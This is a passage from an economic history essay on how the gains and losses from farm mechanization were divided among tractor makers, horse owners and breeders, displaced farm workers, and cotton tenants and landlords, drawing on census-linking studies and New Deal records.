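The rise in land prices is also a flawed measure of landowners' gains because it leaves out what land would have been worth if farmers had kept their horses. Steckel and White estimate that crops would then have taken up nearly all the suitable land in 1954. Landowners might have charged very high rents as a result. On this view, tractors held rents down as the discovery of new land would have, so they could have left landowners worse off even while land prices rose. The argument is weaker if horse farming would have needed millions of extra workers at factory wages, because their pay would have left less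 of the crop's value to cover rent.

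## What did tractor makers earn, and what did horse owners lose?

Most companies that entered the tractor business left within a few years. Two survivors, International Harvester and Deere, earned good returns even through the Depression, but the whole industry's profits were small compared with what tractors saved the country. Horses on American farms lost more than half their value in ten years, which made tractors harder to sell.

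### A crowded business and a price war

Olmstead and Rhode count six firms making tractors in the United States in 1905, 15 in 1910 and 61 in 1915. The wartime boom drew in more, and by 1921 there were 186. By then crop prices had collapsed and farmers had stopped buying machinery.

In January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of the Fordson from $625 to $395. White notes that International Harvester was the only large competitor to match the cut, and sales then boomed for both firms. Few other makers could survive at that price in a depressed market. About two thirds of them left the business between 1921 and 1924, which brought the number back to roughly 60. The cut saved each buyer $230, or 37 percent of the old price, at the manufacturers' expense.

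Ford also left the tractor business, after selling some 850,000 Fordsons in ten years, according to Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery. Tractors were a sideline to cars, and Ford gave them up in 1928 because it needed the factory lines for the new Model A. It came back in 1937 in a venture with the inventor Harry Ferguson. White's figures show each maker's percentage of the wheeled tractors produced.

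| Maker | 1910s | 1920s | 1930s | 1940s | 1950–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 20.1 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 19.3 |
| International Harvester | 21.4 | 28.6 | 44.3 | 32.7 | 30.6 |
| Deere | 4.0 | 6.4 | 21.7 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Allis-Chalmers | 6.2 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| All makers outside the top eight | 28.0 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

### Why the implement companies won

Eight "full-line" companies, which sold nearly every kind of farm implement, made about 26 percent of the wheeled tractors sold in 1921 and 96 percent in 1929, when Harvester alone made 60 percent and Deere made 21 percent. Apart from Ford, the successful tractor makers had all started in farm equipment. Olmstead and Rhode infer that it was easier for implement companies to learn about engines than for car companies to learn about farming. Implement companies already had dealers in farm towns, who sold the machines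 and passed on what farmers thought of them.

Ford only partly fits this pattern, since it outsold everyone in the 1920s and left the business for reasons unrelated to farmers. But the Fordson could not cultivate corn, and Gross finds that Ford had no program to build a tractor that could. Harvester introduced the Farmall in 1925, three years before Deere had a rival model and five years before Allis-Chalmers did.

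Ford's departure probably did as much for Harvester's 60 percent share in 1929 as the Farmall did. By Gross's counts, Harvester built 359,000 tractors of the older type between 1925 and 1930, while the four biggest makers together built 146,000 general-purpose ones. So at least seven in ten of Harvester's tractors in those years were the older type, which Ford had also been selling.

Gross also offers a reason the general-purpose tractor came so late. A more versatile tractor makes other companies' implements more valuable, but the tractor maker isn't paid for that, so it spends too little on versatility. A company that sold its own implements would have kept more of the benefit, which may be why an implement company built one first.

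In 1936, after farmers complained that machinery prices had stayed high while crop prices collapsed, Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, to investigate. The commission's 1938 report attributed the dominance of Harvester and Deere almost entirely to their size and financial strength, which they had built up largely by buying competitors. Harvester began as a 1902 merger of companies that owned more than 85 percent of the harvesting machine industry.

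The commission also objected to "full-line forcing". Dealers worked on yearly contracts, and a big manufacturer could threaten not to renew the contract of a dealer who stocked a rival's machines. Smaller companies that made only a few implements then had trouble finding dealers.

Both explanations depend on the dealers, who brought in useful knowledge and kept some competitors out. Harvester's market share still fell from 60 percent in 1929 to an average of 44 percent in the 1930s and 33 percent in the 1940s, as other full-line companies copied the Farmall and Ford returned.

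### What the survivors earned

The commission calculated each company's average yearly profit from 1927 to 1936 on the money it had invested in farm machinery. For the three companies with losses, the average covers only the years they were operating.

| Company or group | Return on investment |
|---|---|
| Deere | 11.91% |
| International Harvester | 10.61% |
| J. I. Case | 5.43% |
| B. F. Avery | 1.11% |
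| Oliver | −1.39% |
| Minneapolis-Moline | −1.66% |
| Massey-Harris | −5.58% |
| Large full-line companies as a group | 8.5% |
| Small companies as a group | 0.91% |
| All companies combined | 7.98% |

For comparison, *A General View of Industry* (Epstein and Clark, 1934) estimates that American manufacturing corporations earned close to 9 percent before tax in good years of the 1920s and about 2.5 percent in the slump of 1921. Large manufacturers averaged 10.8 percent over 1919–28. In a companion chapter, *Earnings Rates in Different Industries* (Epstein and Clark, 1934), the median of 106 industries earned 12.6 percent over the same ten years.

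Those figures probably understate how well Harvester and Deere did by comparison, because 1919–28 had only one very bad year and 1927–36 had several. A manufacturer that earned 9 percent in six years and 2.5 percent in four would have averaged 6.4 percent. By that rough standard, farm machinery as a whole did slightly better than other manufacturing, Harvester and Deere did much better, and the other five companies in the table did worse. The true average for manufacturing was probably below 6.4 percent, because the Depression was much deeper than the slump of 1921. The two sources may also measure investment differently.

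These are returns on all farm machinery, and tractors usually made up only about 40 percent of sales, according to Time's *Tractor Boom* (1937). Harvester had also done well before it sold many tractors. The stockbrokers Jas. H. Oliphant & Co. reported that Harvester earned between about 9 and 17 percent on its stock from 1909 to 1916. Harvester then lost $47.5 million to wartime destruction abroad and did not fully recover until 1926. Its later profits seem to come from an old advantage in harvesting machines that it extended to tractors.

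In an antitrust case, the government accused Harvester of dominating the industry through lower costs and enormous profits. In its brief to the Supreme Court, International Harvester (1926) replied that its profits had been moderate and that an earlier Federal Trade Commission report was hearsay. Lower costs probably explain part of Harvester's profits. The commission found that other manufacturers generally followed the leaders' prices, and that several large ones, including Massey-Harris and Oliver, lost money at those prices. This suggests that prices were not far above everyone's costs.

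None of these averages includes the companies that failed before 1927. More than a hundred companies had invested in tractors and left the business by 1924, so the return on all the capital invested in tractors since 1905 must have been lower than the survivors' averages.

### Prices in the slump

Tractor prices hardly changed between 1929 and 1933 while most other prices fell, so tractors became more expensive in real terms. Olmstead and Rhode think this slowed the spread of tractors. Ford had faced many competitors in the slump of 1922, but by 1930 only a few large companies were left, and none of them wanted a price war.

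The Federal Trade Commission found that the leading companies had cut production and employment sharply and had offered only temporary discounts in 1932 and 1933. Prices soon rose above their 1929 level. Harvester made more profit in 1937 than in 1929, although farmers' cash income was about 18 percent lower. The commission concluded that machinery prices had fallen substantially only where there was real competition, citing the years when car companies made tractors.

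Official prices may exaggerate what farmers paid. Dealers complained to the commission that manufacturers made them take more machines than they could sell at a profit, and that many of these sold below the suggested price. The large companies generally avoided undercutting one another, but in the recession of 1938 Allis-Chalmers introduced a $495 tractor, $200 below the market. Time reported that its farm implement sales in the first half of that year were 10 percent higher than a year earlier, while competitors' sales fell 20 percent.

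Even at their most profitable, tractor makers could not have taken much of the total gain. Olmstead and Rhode report that farmers spent about $2.2 billion on tractors in 1955: $1.1 billion on fuel and oil, $0.4 billion on repairs and maintenance, and $0.7 billion on new machines, net of what they got back on old ones. If manufacturers had kept 15 cents of each dollar spent on new machines as profit, they would have earned about $105 million. A social saving of 3 to 7 percent of national output was worth $11 billion to $26 billion in 1954, so that profit would have been at most 1 percent of it. High prices probably did more harm by delaying purchases in the early 1930s than by enriching the manufacturers.

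### Dobbin's q

Farmers had to invest in horses as well. A colt takes about three years to grow into a working animal, and its owner has to feed it all that time. In 1912 the government asked its crop reporters around the country what raising a colt cost. Olmstead and Rhode combine the answers with yearly prices for grain, hay, labor, land and credit to estimate the cost of raising a horse in each year up to 1960. They then divide the price of a grown horse by this cost.

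"Dobbin's q" is the market price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one. The name is a pun on "Tobin's q", named after the economist James Tobin, which is the market price of an asset divided by the cost of producing another one. Suppose a horse costs $100 to raise. If grown horses sell for $120, the ratio is 1.2 and breeding pays. If they sell for $70, the ratio is 0.7, and a farmer who needs a horse would save money by buying one instead of breeding it.

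The ratio fell steeply in the early 1920s, recovered a little in the mid-1930s and then fell again. The share of colts among all horses and mules followed it closely. Since both declined over several decades, they could seem related even if neither affected the other. Olmstead and Rhode therefore compare year-to-year changes from 1914 to 1960 and allow breeders three years to react fully. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the share of colts by about 7 to 9 percent, depending on how they estimate the cost of raising a horse.

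The breeding trade shrank quickly. Many states required owners to register stallions and jacks (the male donkeys used to breed mules) before offering them for hire. In six important breeding states, registrations peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two thirds by the mid-1920s. The registration fee was small in most states, so the owners who stopped registering had probably left the business. By 1931 USDA estimated that breeders were raising only half of the 1 million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts needed each year to maintain the number of horses and mules. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

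### Who bore the loss

The tractor was only one reason horses lost so much of their value between 1915 and 1925. Cars and trucks were also replacing horses in towns. In one estimate that Olmstead and Rhode cite, the number of horses off farms fell from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925, so farmers lost most of their city market for horses. The general fall in farm prices after 1920 lowered horse prices too.

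A farmer who kept the team at work lost little, because the horses pulled the plow as well as before. Owners who had to sell, including farmers who had counted on the sale of a team to help pay for a tractor, lost money, and the buyers gained the same amount.

Breeders had no such offset. In 1920, 73 percent of farms had horses but only 1.5 percent had a stallion. The country had about 129,000 stallions and more than 8 million geldings (castrated males), and a stallion was worth about five times as much as a gelding. Most of the difference was the value of its future colts, which presumably disappeared when farmers stopped breeding their mares. Losses must have been greatest in Missouri and the surrounding states, which supplied horses and mules to the rest of the country.

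Horse owners' total loss was still modest compared with the gain from tractors. Steckel and White valued the work animals and machinery of 1910 at $12.52 per acre of crops, or $4.1 billion over about 330 million acres. That is nearly $12 billion at 1955 prices. If all of it, including plows, had become worthless at once, the loss would have about equaled one year of savings from tractors, which the low estimate puts at 3 percent of output.

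The Horse Association of America, a lobby for horse owners, blamed tractors for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s. It argued that farmers who had once grown feed for their horses now had to buy fuel. Olmstead and Rhode reply that in 1955 tractors accounted for only about 6 percent of what farmers spent on production and living. But that figure is weak evidence about the early 1920s, when many farmers were still paying for their tractors after crop prices had collapsed.

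### Cheap horses as competition

Tractor makers could cut production when demand fell, but nobody could quickly reduce the number of horses, so the price of horses fell until enough farmers found them worth keeping. Feed also became cheaper, which helped farmers who kept horses even more than the lower price of the animals did.

The average tractor owner in the 1918 Illinois survey about broke even. If feed had been a quarter cheaper, that owner would have lost about $68 that year. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that studies comparing tractors and horses at current prices mainly showed that the market for horses was working. A better comparison sets the tractor against the full cost of raising a new horse.

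Competition from horses also limited what tractor makers could charge. Even a company with 60 percent of the market could not charge more than a farmer would save by giving up horses, and that saving shrank as horses and feed became cheaper. The lower prices also meant that farmers who waited to buy a tractor lost less than the hundred-farm example suggested. In that example, a farmer with horses lost 20 cents a bushel when wheat sold for 80 cents. If cheaper horses and feed had cut that farmer's costs from $1.00 to $0.90, the loss would have been 10 cents, and breeders and feed growers would have borne much of the rest.

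Low prices could keep horses competitive only while farmers still had work that a tractor could not do. Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse.

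## What happened to the farm workers whom tractors displaced?

Farm machines displaced hired men far more often than they displaced farmers, and how the hired men fared depended heavily on when they lost their jobs. Between 1910 and 1920 most of them found other work near home, though probably at lower pay than other men who left farming. In the early 1930s there was often no other work, and many families moved to poorer land where they could grow their own food.

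Economists call the loss of a job or task to a machine *displacement*. By 1960 tractors were saving the labor of at least 1.7 million people a year, but that total doesn't show whether the displaced workers ended up better or worse off. Three recent studies use records of individuals to find out. These records became available when researchers began linking each person's entries in successive censuses.

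### Tracing the same men

French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, tests whether men who worked on farms in 1910 were more likely to leave farming by 1920 in counties that bought more machinery. The study follows about 320,000 of these men who could be matched to the 1920 census. It measures machinery purchases by the growth in the value of farm equipment per acre between 1910 and 1920. This covers all machinery, including bigger plows and tillage tools, because few farms had a tractor yet.

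A simple comparison of counties could mislead, because farmers may buy machines after their workers have already left for factory jobs. French therefore predicts each county's investment in machines from the ruggedness of its land, allowing for soil, climate and state, and then compares men in counties with high and low predicted investment. Tractors and wide implements work badly on steep, uneven ground, so farmers in rugged counties had less reason to buy them. French measures ruggedness by taking points on each county's most fertile land and comparing the height of each with that of eight neighboring points about 10 meters away.

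This works only if small bumps in the land affected workers solely through machinery. French checks this in two ways. Ruggedness made almost no difference to the value of farm output per worker in 1900, but by 1920 rugged counties lagged behind. If rugged counties were simply poorer places to find work, ruggedness might also have affected whether white-collar workers and laborers outside farming changed jobs, but it had no detectable effect.

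The table shows the effect of raising a county's investment by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average county and one that invested more than five sixths of the others did.

| Work in 1910 | Left farming by 1920 | Extra exits from higher investment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All farm workers | 31.7% | 3.8 points | 2.2 |
| Farmers and unpaid family | 28.8% | 2.5 points | 2.3 |
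| Hired workers | 49.8% | 9.8 points | 4.9 |

Only the estimate for hired workers is about twice its standard error. This makes sense, because a farmer who needed less help could let a hired man go more easily than a son. French estimates that machines explain at most 9 percent of moves out of farming in that decade. Half of the hired men left, and most of them would have gone without any new machinery.

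The 1920 census did not record wages, so French values each man's 1920 job at what it paid in his county in 1940, and values a farmer's work at farm output per worker minus the cost of supplies, land and equipment. By this measure, one standard deviation more investment raised returns by about 27 percent for men who had been farmers in 1910. It made no clear difference to hired men as a group, but those who had left farming held jobs that paid about 10 percent less than the jobs of similar men from counties with less investment.

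That last estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 7 points. Among the men French could find again in 1940, actual wages were about a third lower, though this estimate is also uncertain. The displaced men were no more likely than others to be out of work in 1920 or to have moved to another county or state. They seem to have taken worse jobs close to home. White and literate men are overrepresented in the linked records. About 84 percent of the farm workers French could have studied were white, compared with 91 percent of those in the sample, so the results are less informative about Black farm workers.

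### Adding up gains and losses

Comparing counties can't show how much the whole country gained, because cheaper food and higher pay spread to places that bought few machines. French estimates the total with a model economy that has four kinds of work: skilled nonfarm jobs, unskilled nonfarm jobs, running a farm, and hired farm labor. The model has two farming regions that start out identical.

Each year, workers in the model learn how good they would be at each kind of work, spend what they earn, and choose an occupation for the next year. Those who change occupation lose some skill and some happiness, and the lost happiness represents things like leaving friends behind. About 4 percent of workers die each year and are replaced by young people whose skills depend partly on their fathers' skills and income.

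Then hired workers in one region suddenly become more productive. Demand for farm output rises only a little, so farms need fewer hired workers, and some leave. French sets the size of the productivity increase so that the difference between the two regions in how many hired workers leave matches the difference in the census records.

French simulates 30,000 workers for 45 years, once with the jump and once without it, giving each worker the same luck both times. Each worker's gain or loss is the difference in lifetime well-being between the two simulations, converted into an amount of first-year consumption. About 84 percent of the workers gained. For every $100 the winners gained, the losers lost $11, so the winners could have compensated them in full and kept $89, but nothing in the model makes them do so.

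The 11 percent includes people who were children when the change came, many of whom started work after the worst of the upheaval. Among adults, losses were 18 percent of gains. If the share of adults who lost was also 16 percent, the average loser lost about nine tenths as much as the average winner gained.

In the model, firms produce everything with labor alone, so there are no land or landlords and workers receive the entire surplus. If some of the surplus went into higher land prices after 1940, the workers' share was smaller. The model also has no unemployment, so a displaced farmhand always has a job the next year. French treats the region without the jump as having no new machinery, which probably understates both gains and losses.

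The model also matches the real economy of 1910 poorly in some respects. About 30 percent of workers had skilled jobs outside farming that year, and 29 percent ran farms. The model's figures are 82 and 57 percent, which can't both be shares of one workforce. The finding that most people gained and a minority lost heavily is plausible, but the 11 percent figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

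### Older men in the Midwest

Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, studies tractors by linking the 1910 records of men in ten Midwestern states to their records from 1930 and 1940. Because early tractors suited wheat and hay better than corn, Eisner uses the crops each county grew in 1910 to predict how many tractors it would have later.

In the most careful comparison, Eisner compares farm workers with other workers in the same county to see whether the gap between them was wider where there were more tractors. This removes the influence of anything that affected everyone in a county alike, such as a new factory or a bank failure. The estimates imply that three more tractors per 1,000 acres, about the national average for cropland in 1930, made men who had worked on farms in 1910 almost 5 percentage points less likely to have a job in 1930. Nearly all of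 this drop came from men leaving the labor force. By 1940 the effect had shrunk to about 1 point, perhaps because some of the men had died.

Tractors may not have harmed all of these men. Even the youngest were middle-aged by 1930, and Eisner does not separate farmers from hired hands. Some may have been owners who rented out their land or passed the farm to a son. In 1940, former farm workers in counties with more tractors earned less in wages but were more likely to have over $50 a year in other income, which could include rent. An owner living on rent and a hired man who had given up looking for work would both count as out of the labor force.

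The method has problems too, as Eisner acknowledges. If the crops affected workers only by leading farmers to adopt tractors, estimates based on hay, wheat and rye should roughly agree, and in most cases they don't. The method also finds effects on employment and migration from 1900 to 1910, when there were almost no tractors to cause them. Wheat counties may already have been changing for reasons unrelated to tractors.

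### What happened to their sons

The two studies disagree about the next generation. The table compares French's sample of farmers' sons across the country with Eisner's sample of boys living on Midwestern farms. The first column shows the effect of one standard deviation more investment, and the second shows the effect of three more tractors per 1,000 acres.

| | Farmers' sons, nationwide | Farm boys, Midwest |
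|---|---|---|
| Age in 1910 | 12 or under | Under 18 |
| Compared with | Farmers' sons in counties with less investment | Boys in the same county who did not live on farms |
| Working in farming in 1940 | No clear difference | 10 points more likely |
| Schooling | Half a year more | 4 points less likely to have had any high school |
| Wages in 1940 | 17% higher, among those outside farming | $129 a year lower, among all |

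The disagreement over wages is smaller than it looks. A man who ran his own farm usually had no wages to report, so average wages would be lower in an area where more sons became farmers, even if all of them were doing well. Farmers' sons who worked outside farming earned about $1,200 in 1940. If another 10 percent of a group farmed and reported no wages, the group's average would fall by about $120, nearly all of the gap that Eisner finds.

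Eisner and French also use different comparison groups. Eisner finds that boys who lived off the farm were more likely to have factory jobs in 1940 if their county had more tractors. Farm boys in those counties could therefore fall behind their neighbors in town and still do better than farm boys elsewhere, the group French compares them with.

The findings on whether machines kept sons in farming are harder to reconcile. The effect may depend on the period, since French measures equipment bought before 1920 and Eisner measures tractors up to 1940. By then, tractors could do most of the work on a corn farm, and the Depression had closed off many other jobs. But the estimate that farm boys stayed in farming is also one of those with conflicting results for hay, wheat and rye, so it deserves less weight.

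Eisner concludes that new machines required new skills, which young people picked up more easily than their fathers did. Eisner doesn't test this directly but relies on oral histories collected in Minnesota in the 1980s, many of which describe farming long after the first tractors arrived.

Only French looks separately at the sons of men who left farming. Among sons whose fathers had left by 1920, those from counties with one standard deviation more investment earned about 24 percent less in 1940. The standard error is large enough that the true effect could be zero, and French finds no effect on the sons of hired men as a whole. Fathers whom machines pushed out may also have differed from fathers who left by choice, although the two groups were equally likely to be literate. The evidence that displaced workers' sons lost is weaker than the evidence that farmers' sons gained.

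### Going back to the land

The farm population fell from 32 million in 1920 to 30.5 million in 1927 as people took jobs in town. The Depression reversed this movement, and the farm population grew by 2 million between 1930 and 1933 even though crop prices had collapsed.

Boone and Wilse-Samson, in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, trace where these people went by linking the 1930 and 1940 census records of more than 9 million men. The 1940 census also asked where people had lived in 1935, which gives a third point in time. Men were more likely to move to a farm if their county's factories made durable goods such as cars and machinery, for which demand had fallen most. Federal relief was scarce before 1933, and a farm offered food and shelter. Many movers returned to their birth state, which suggests they were going back to relatives.

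Displaced farm workers mostly went to poor farms on rough land. Boone and Wilse-Samson also use the slope of the land to identify places suited to machinery. Rural counties with an average slope 10 percentage points steeper, about one standard deviation, had farm populations about 5 percent larger in 1935, allowing for their farm populations in 1930. Farm residents in the flatter, more mechanized counties were more likely to leave but no more likely to move off farms altogether, so many must have moved to other farms.

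There is little sign that people moved to rugged counties for paid work. Farms there did not hire noticeably more labor than farms in flat counties between 1930 and 1935, but the value of vegetables that families grew for themselves rose more. Families also supplied more of the labor on rugged farms, and by 1937 unemployment was higher in those counties. Boone and Wilse-Samson describe this ability to live off the land as a kind of insurance that mechanized farming had taken away. Flat land could have fed these families just as well, but they could not get access to it.

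Landowners were much better protected than tenants. Farm residents who owned their homes were much less likely than renters to leave their county between 1930 and 1935. Farm population fell most in places with many tenants, and the ruggedness of the land affected whether tenants stayed more than whether owners did.

About 19 percent of Black men living off farms in 1930 had moved to a farm by 1935, compared with 8 percent of white men. Two thirds of the Black men who moved to a farm from the North went to the South, although many families had moved the other way in the previous twenty years. Some of these apparent moves are errors, because a man matched to the wrong record usually appears to have moved.

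The tractor was only part of the reason flat counties lost people. Their farms were also larger and sold more of what they grew, so the fall in crop prices hurt them more. Federal payments for cutting production may also have led landlords to remove tenants. When Boone and Wilse-Samson control for these payments, the link with ruggedness remains, but some estimates become much smaller. Much of the movement to farms also happened before the payments began.

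### Pushed off the farm or pulled to town

Workers leave farming for two broad reasons. The first, which economists call labor push, is that better farm methods let fewer people grow the food a country wants. Because people don't want much more food as they get richer, some farm workers are no longer needed. The second, labor pull, is that better methods in industry raise what factories can pay, which attracts farm workers whether or not farming has changed.

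In *Structural Change Out of Agriculture*, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2011) use a model with both push and pull forces to study 12 industrialized countries since the nineteenth century. They conclude that pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960. In their 2009 draft, which also used American data back to 1800, they found that pull dominated on average. Neither version shows clearly which force dominated between 1920 and 1960, when tractors replaced most American horses.

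The American evidence suggests that machinery became a more important reason for leaving farming over those decades. French attributes at most 9 percent of exits from farming in the 1910s to machinery. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors saved labor equal to at least 27 percent of the fall in farm employment between 1910 and 1960. These estimates measure different things, but they fit Pardey and Alston's figures, which show productivity growing more slowly in farming than in the rest of the private economy before 1950 and faster afterward.

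Push and pull also reinforce each other, so it may not be possible to separate how many workers left because of each. Higher wages in town make hired men more expensive, which gives farmers a reason to buy tractors. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, rising wages explain much of the tractor's spread. *The Origins of Structural Transformation* (Caunedo, Felix and Manysheva, 2025) finds something similar for Brazil. In its model, making it easier to start working outside farming draws people off the land, and the remaining farms merge and mechanize. If farms in the model can't mechanize, far fewer people leave.

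The difference for workers is mainly whether they choose to leave. Those who leave for better jobs gain, even if their employers then replace them with machines, but those whose employers buy the machines first have to take whatever work they can find.

### What a lost farm job cost

A displaced worker loses the difference between the old job and the best one still available. Machines affected how many men had to look for work, but the jobs they found depended largely on employers outside farming.

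French's figures give a rough idea of the cost in the 1910s, when the First World War had created many factory jobs. At 1940 pay rates, hired men who had left farming by 1920 held jobs that paid an average of $1,046 a year, compared with about $540 for men still in farming. If all the leavers in a high-investment county shared the 10 percent shortfall equally, they still averaged about $940.

But machines had pushed out only one in six of those leavers, and the rest would have gone anyway. If the whole shortfall fell on the men who were pushed out, they earned around $560, about half as much as the other leavers and close to what men still in farming earned. Even so, they may have been worse off, because living in town cost more and many farmhands had received meals and a bed as part of their pay.

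The displaced men's local job market seems to have mattered more than the kind of work they found. When French values their jobs at national instead of county pay, about three quarters of the shortfall disappears. They did much the same work as other men who had left farming, but in counties where that work paid less. One explanation is that displaced men competed with each other for a limited number of unskilled jobs. They rarely moved away, so higher wages in distant cities did little to help them.

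In the early 1930s, towns stopped hiring and flat counties began losing farm people to rugged ones. In the 1920s, the slope of the land had no clear effect on the growth of the farm population. Boone and Wilse-Samson contrast the early 1930s with the boom after the Second World War, when millions of people left farming while employment and wages grew quickly. None of the three studies follows individual farm workers through that boom, so the evidence that displaced workers did better then comes from national totals, which could hide many who did badly.

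The gain from the tractor also depended on the job market. Steckel and White assume in their estimate that everyone who left farming found a job at average industrial pay. A farmhand who lost his job in 1932 and went to grow vegetables on a relative's hillside produced far less than that, so the country gained much less from the labor his old employer saved.

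## Did cotton and tomato machines divide the gains in the same way?

In the cotton South, landowners gained more from mechanization than the people who worked their land, and federal money helped them do so. California tomato growers bought harvesting machines soon after the government stopped letting them bring in Mexican contract workers, and the remaining farmworkers got no noticeable raise. In both crops, the machines replaced people who owned no land, but the workers had different alternatives and the government played a different role.

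### Half the crop

Owners of large cotton farms divided them into plots and let families work them for a share of the crop. Under the usual terms described in Fligstein (1983), *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, a sharecropper worked 20 to 30 acres and supplied the labor and half the fertilizer. The landlord gave the orders, took half the cotton, and supplied everything else, including the house, mule and seed. A share tenant, who owned a mule and tools, kept two thirds or three quarters of the cotton. About four in five Black farmers were tenants of some kind, compared with one in two white farmers.

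A tractor could plow, plant and cultivate cotton. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) cite a 1933 estimate in *When the Levee Breaks* that replacing mules and horses with tractors for this work was associated with a 30 percent reduction in labor. But people still picked the crop by hand in the fall, so a landlord who sent families away in the spring would have had to find them again. Whatley (1987) argues in *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization* that landlords therefore preferred year-long contracts. A family that received its share only after the harvest had good reason to stay and pick the crop.

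Those contracts took away much of the landlord's reason to buy a tractor. The family received half the cotton whether it did the spring work with a mule or the landlord's tractor did it. Unless the landlord also cut the family's share, the tractor saved the cost of the mule but none of the cost of the labor.

Fligstein adds that Southern landlords had little cash for machinery and made money by selling their tenants food and supplies on credit, so a landlord who removed a tenant also lost a customer. Other economists attribute the South's slow mechanization to small farms, low wages or the nature of cotton itself. Cotton itself can't be the whole explanation, because California growers mechanized it before the South did. They hired seasonal pickers instead of keeping tenants, though they also had larger and flatter fields.

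### Paid to plant less

In 1932 cotton sold for 6 cents a pound, and unsold American cotton had reached 9.7 million bales, up from 2.3 million in 1928. Lower prices did little to clear it. Whatley (1983), in *Labor for the Picking*, cites an estimate of 0.12 for the elasticity of demand for cotton between 1914 and 1929, so a 1 percent smaller crop would have raised the price by about 8 percent. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 therefore paid farmers to plant less. By 1935 cotton growers had enrolled 94 percent of the eligible acreage, according to Fishback and colleagues.

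Whatley argues that the program and the Depression together removed the obstacle to tractors. The payments made control of cotton land more valuable but gave tenants no secure right to a share of the money. With mass unemployment, landlords could count on finding pickers in the fall. In Mississippi the average rate for picking 100 pounds fell from $1.14 in 1925–30 to $0.51 in 1930–40. Landlords began to replace tenants and mules with tractors and day laborers, although observers in the 1920s had expected this to happen only after someone built a machine that could pick cotton.

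Many landlords kept the tenants' part of the money. Myrdal (1944), in *An American Dilemma*, a study of race in the United States, reports that county committees upheld many complaints about this even though landowners were over-represented on the committees. Holley's *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program* reports that tenants had no seats on them.

The government later paid tenants directly and raised their share, but this gave landlords a stronger reason to get rid of them. In a sample of about 3,000 plantation families, the average payment to a tenant rose from $11 in 1934 to $27 in 1937, almost a tenth of the family's cash income. A landlord who replaced 50 such families with day laborers could hope to collect another $1,350 a year, enough to buy two of the $495 tractors that Allis-Chalmers introduced in 1938. The contracts required landlords to keep their normal number of tenants,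 but Myrdal thought the rule was nearly impossible to enforce.

The number of sharecroppers fell by almost a third between 1930 and 1940, mostly after 1935, when tenants' terms had improved. Many of the families stayed on as wage laborers, usually with even less security than before.

### Did the payments push tenants out?

Fligstein holds the program responsible for the displacement and argues that landlords used the proceeds to buy tractors. The economist Lee Alston, whose work Fishback and colleagues summarize, disagrees. He argues that tenants had so few alternatives in the Depression that landlords could make them sign over their payments or accept a smaller share of the crop, and had no need to evict them. In his view, tractors were improving anyway, and they reduced sharecropping because wage laborers are easier to supervise on a mechanized farm. Plantation records from Jefferson County,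 Arkansas, give Alston some support. Between 1930 and 1937, croppers there tended to remain croppers, while some wage workers moved up to cropping and tenants moved down to it.

Evidence from one county is a weak basis for rejecting a pattern across the South. *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* (2013) concludes that the program played a significant role in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, and Black tenants who ran their own plots. Myrdal also held it directly responsible, but added that without it cotton prices would have stayed low until growers cut output and jobs anyway. So some of these families would have lost their places under any policy.

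The disagreement matters more for the history of sharecropping than for the division of the gain, because landlords captured the payment whether they evicted a family or made it sign the money away. Fishback and colleagues report that counties with more of this spending had almost no increase in retail sales and more people moving away. They also report that infant mortality in the South rose among both Black and white families. These results seem unlikely if much of the money had reached the poorest people on the land.

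### The machine that picked cotton

The Depression made tractors attractive to cotton planters but made picking machines much less so. By Whatley's figures, picking a 500-pound bale by hand cost $16.29 in the late 1920s and $7.29 in the 1930s. At 6 percent interest, a hypothetical machine that cost $1,500, lasted ten years and took $5 a bale to run would have had to pick about 18 bales a year to pay for itself at the earlier hand-picking cost, and about 89 at the later one.

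International Harvester began commercial production of a cotton picker in April 1948. The machine was mounted on a Farmall tractor, which the driver steered backward down the rows. Over the next two decades hand picking almost disappeared. To find out why, Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, estimated supply and demand in the market for hand pickers. They attributed 79 percent of the decline to higher wages in other jobs and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting.

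Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, came close to reversing Peterson and Kislev's result. They point out that pay for picking fell 31 percent after inflation between 1949 and 1964. If workers had mainly been leaving for better jobs, growers would have had to offer more to keep them. Peterson and Kislev also started their data in 1930, 18 years before the machine went on general sale, and had to estimate its costs for the missing years from the cost of harvesting wheat.

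Grove and Heinicke studied 12 states from 1949 to 1964 and included cotton prices and government programs as possible causes. The table shows how much of the yearly fall in hand-picked cotton they attribute to each cause. A negative number means the cause slowed the fall.

| Version of the estimate | Cheaper machines | Lower cotton prices | Higher wages elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate supply and demand equations | 47% | 3% | 4% |
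| The same, with yields affecting supply only, as in Peterson and Kislev | 10% | 4% | 26% |
| One combined equation | 56% | 9% | −7% |
| One combined equation, allowing for events in each year | 65% | 17% | −4% |

Peterson and Kislev's 79 percent comes from comparing wages only with machines. The same comparison in Grove and Heinicke's data (second row) still attributes nearly three quarters of the combined effect to wages, but the two causes together explain barely a third of the decline.

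Grove and Heinicke's figures have weak points too. Some are negative, which would mean that better wages elsewhere kept people in the cotton fields. That is implausible, and the figures are probably negative because wages and cotton yields rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Rising yields also meant more cotton to pick, which offset much of the effect of the other causes, so the combined equations explain only 19 to 45 percent of the net decline before counting one government program. The fall in picking pay is better evidence than any of the percentages. Both accounts may be right about different years, since Grove and Heinicke suggest that higher wages mattered more during the Second World War.

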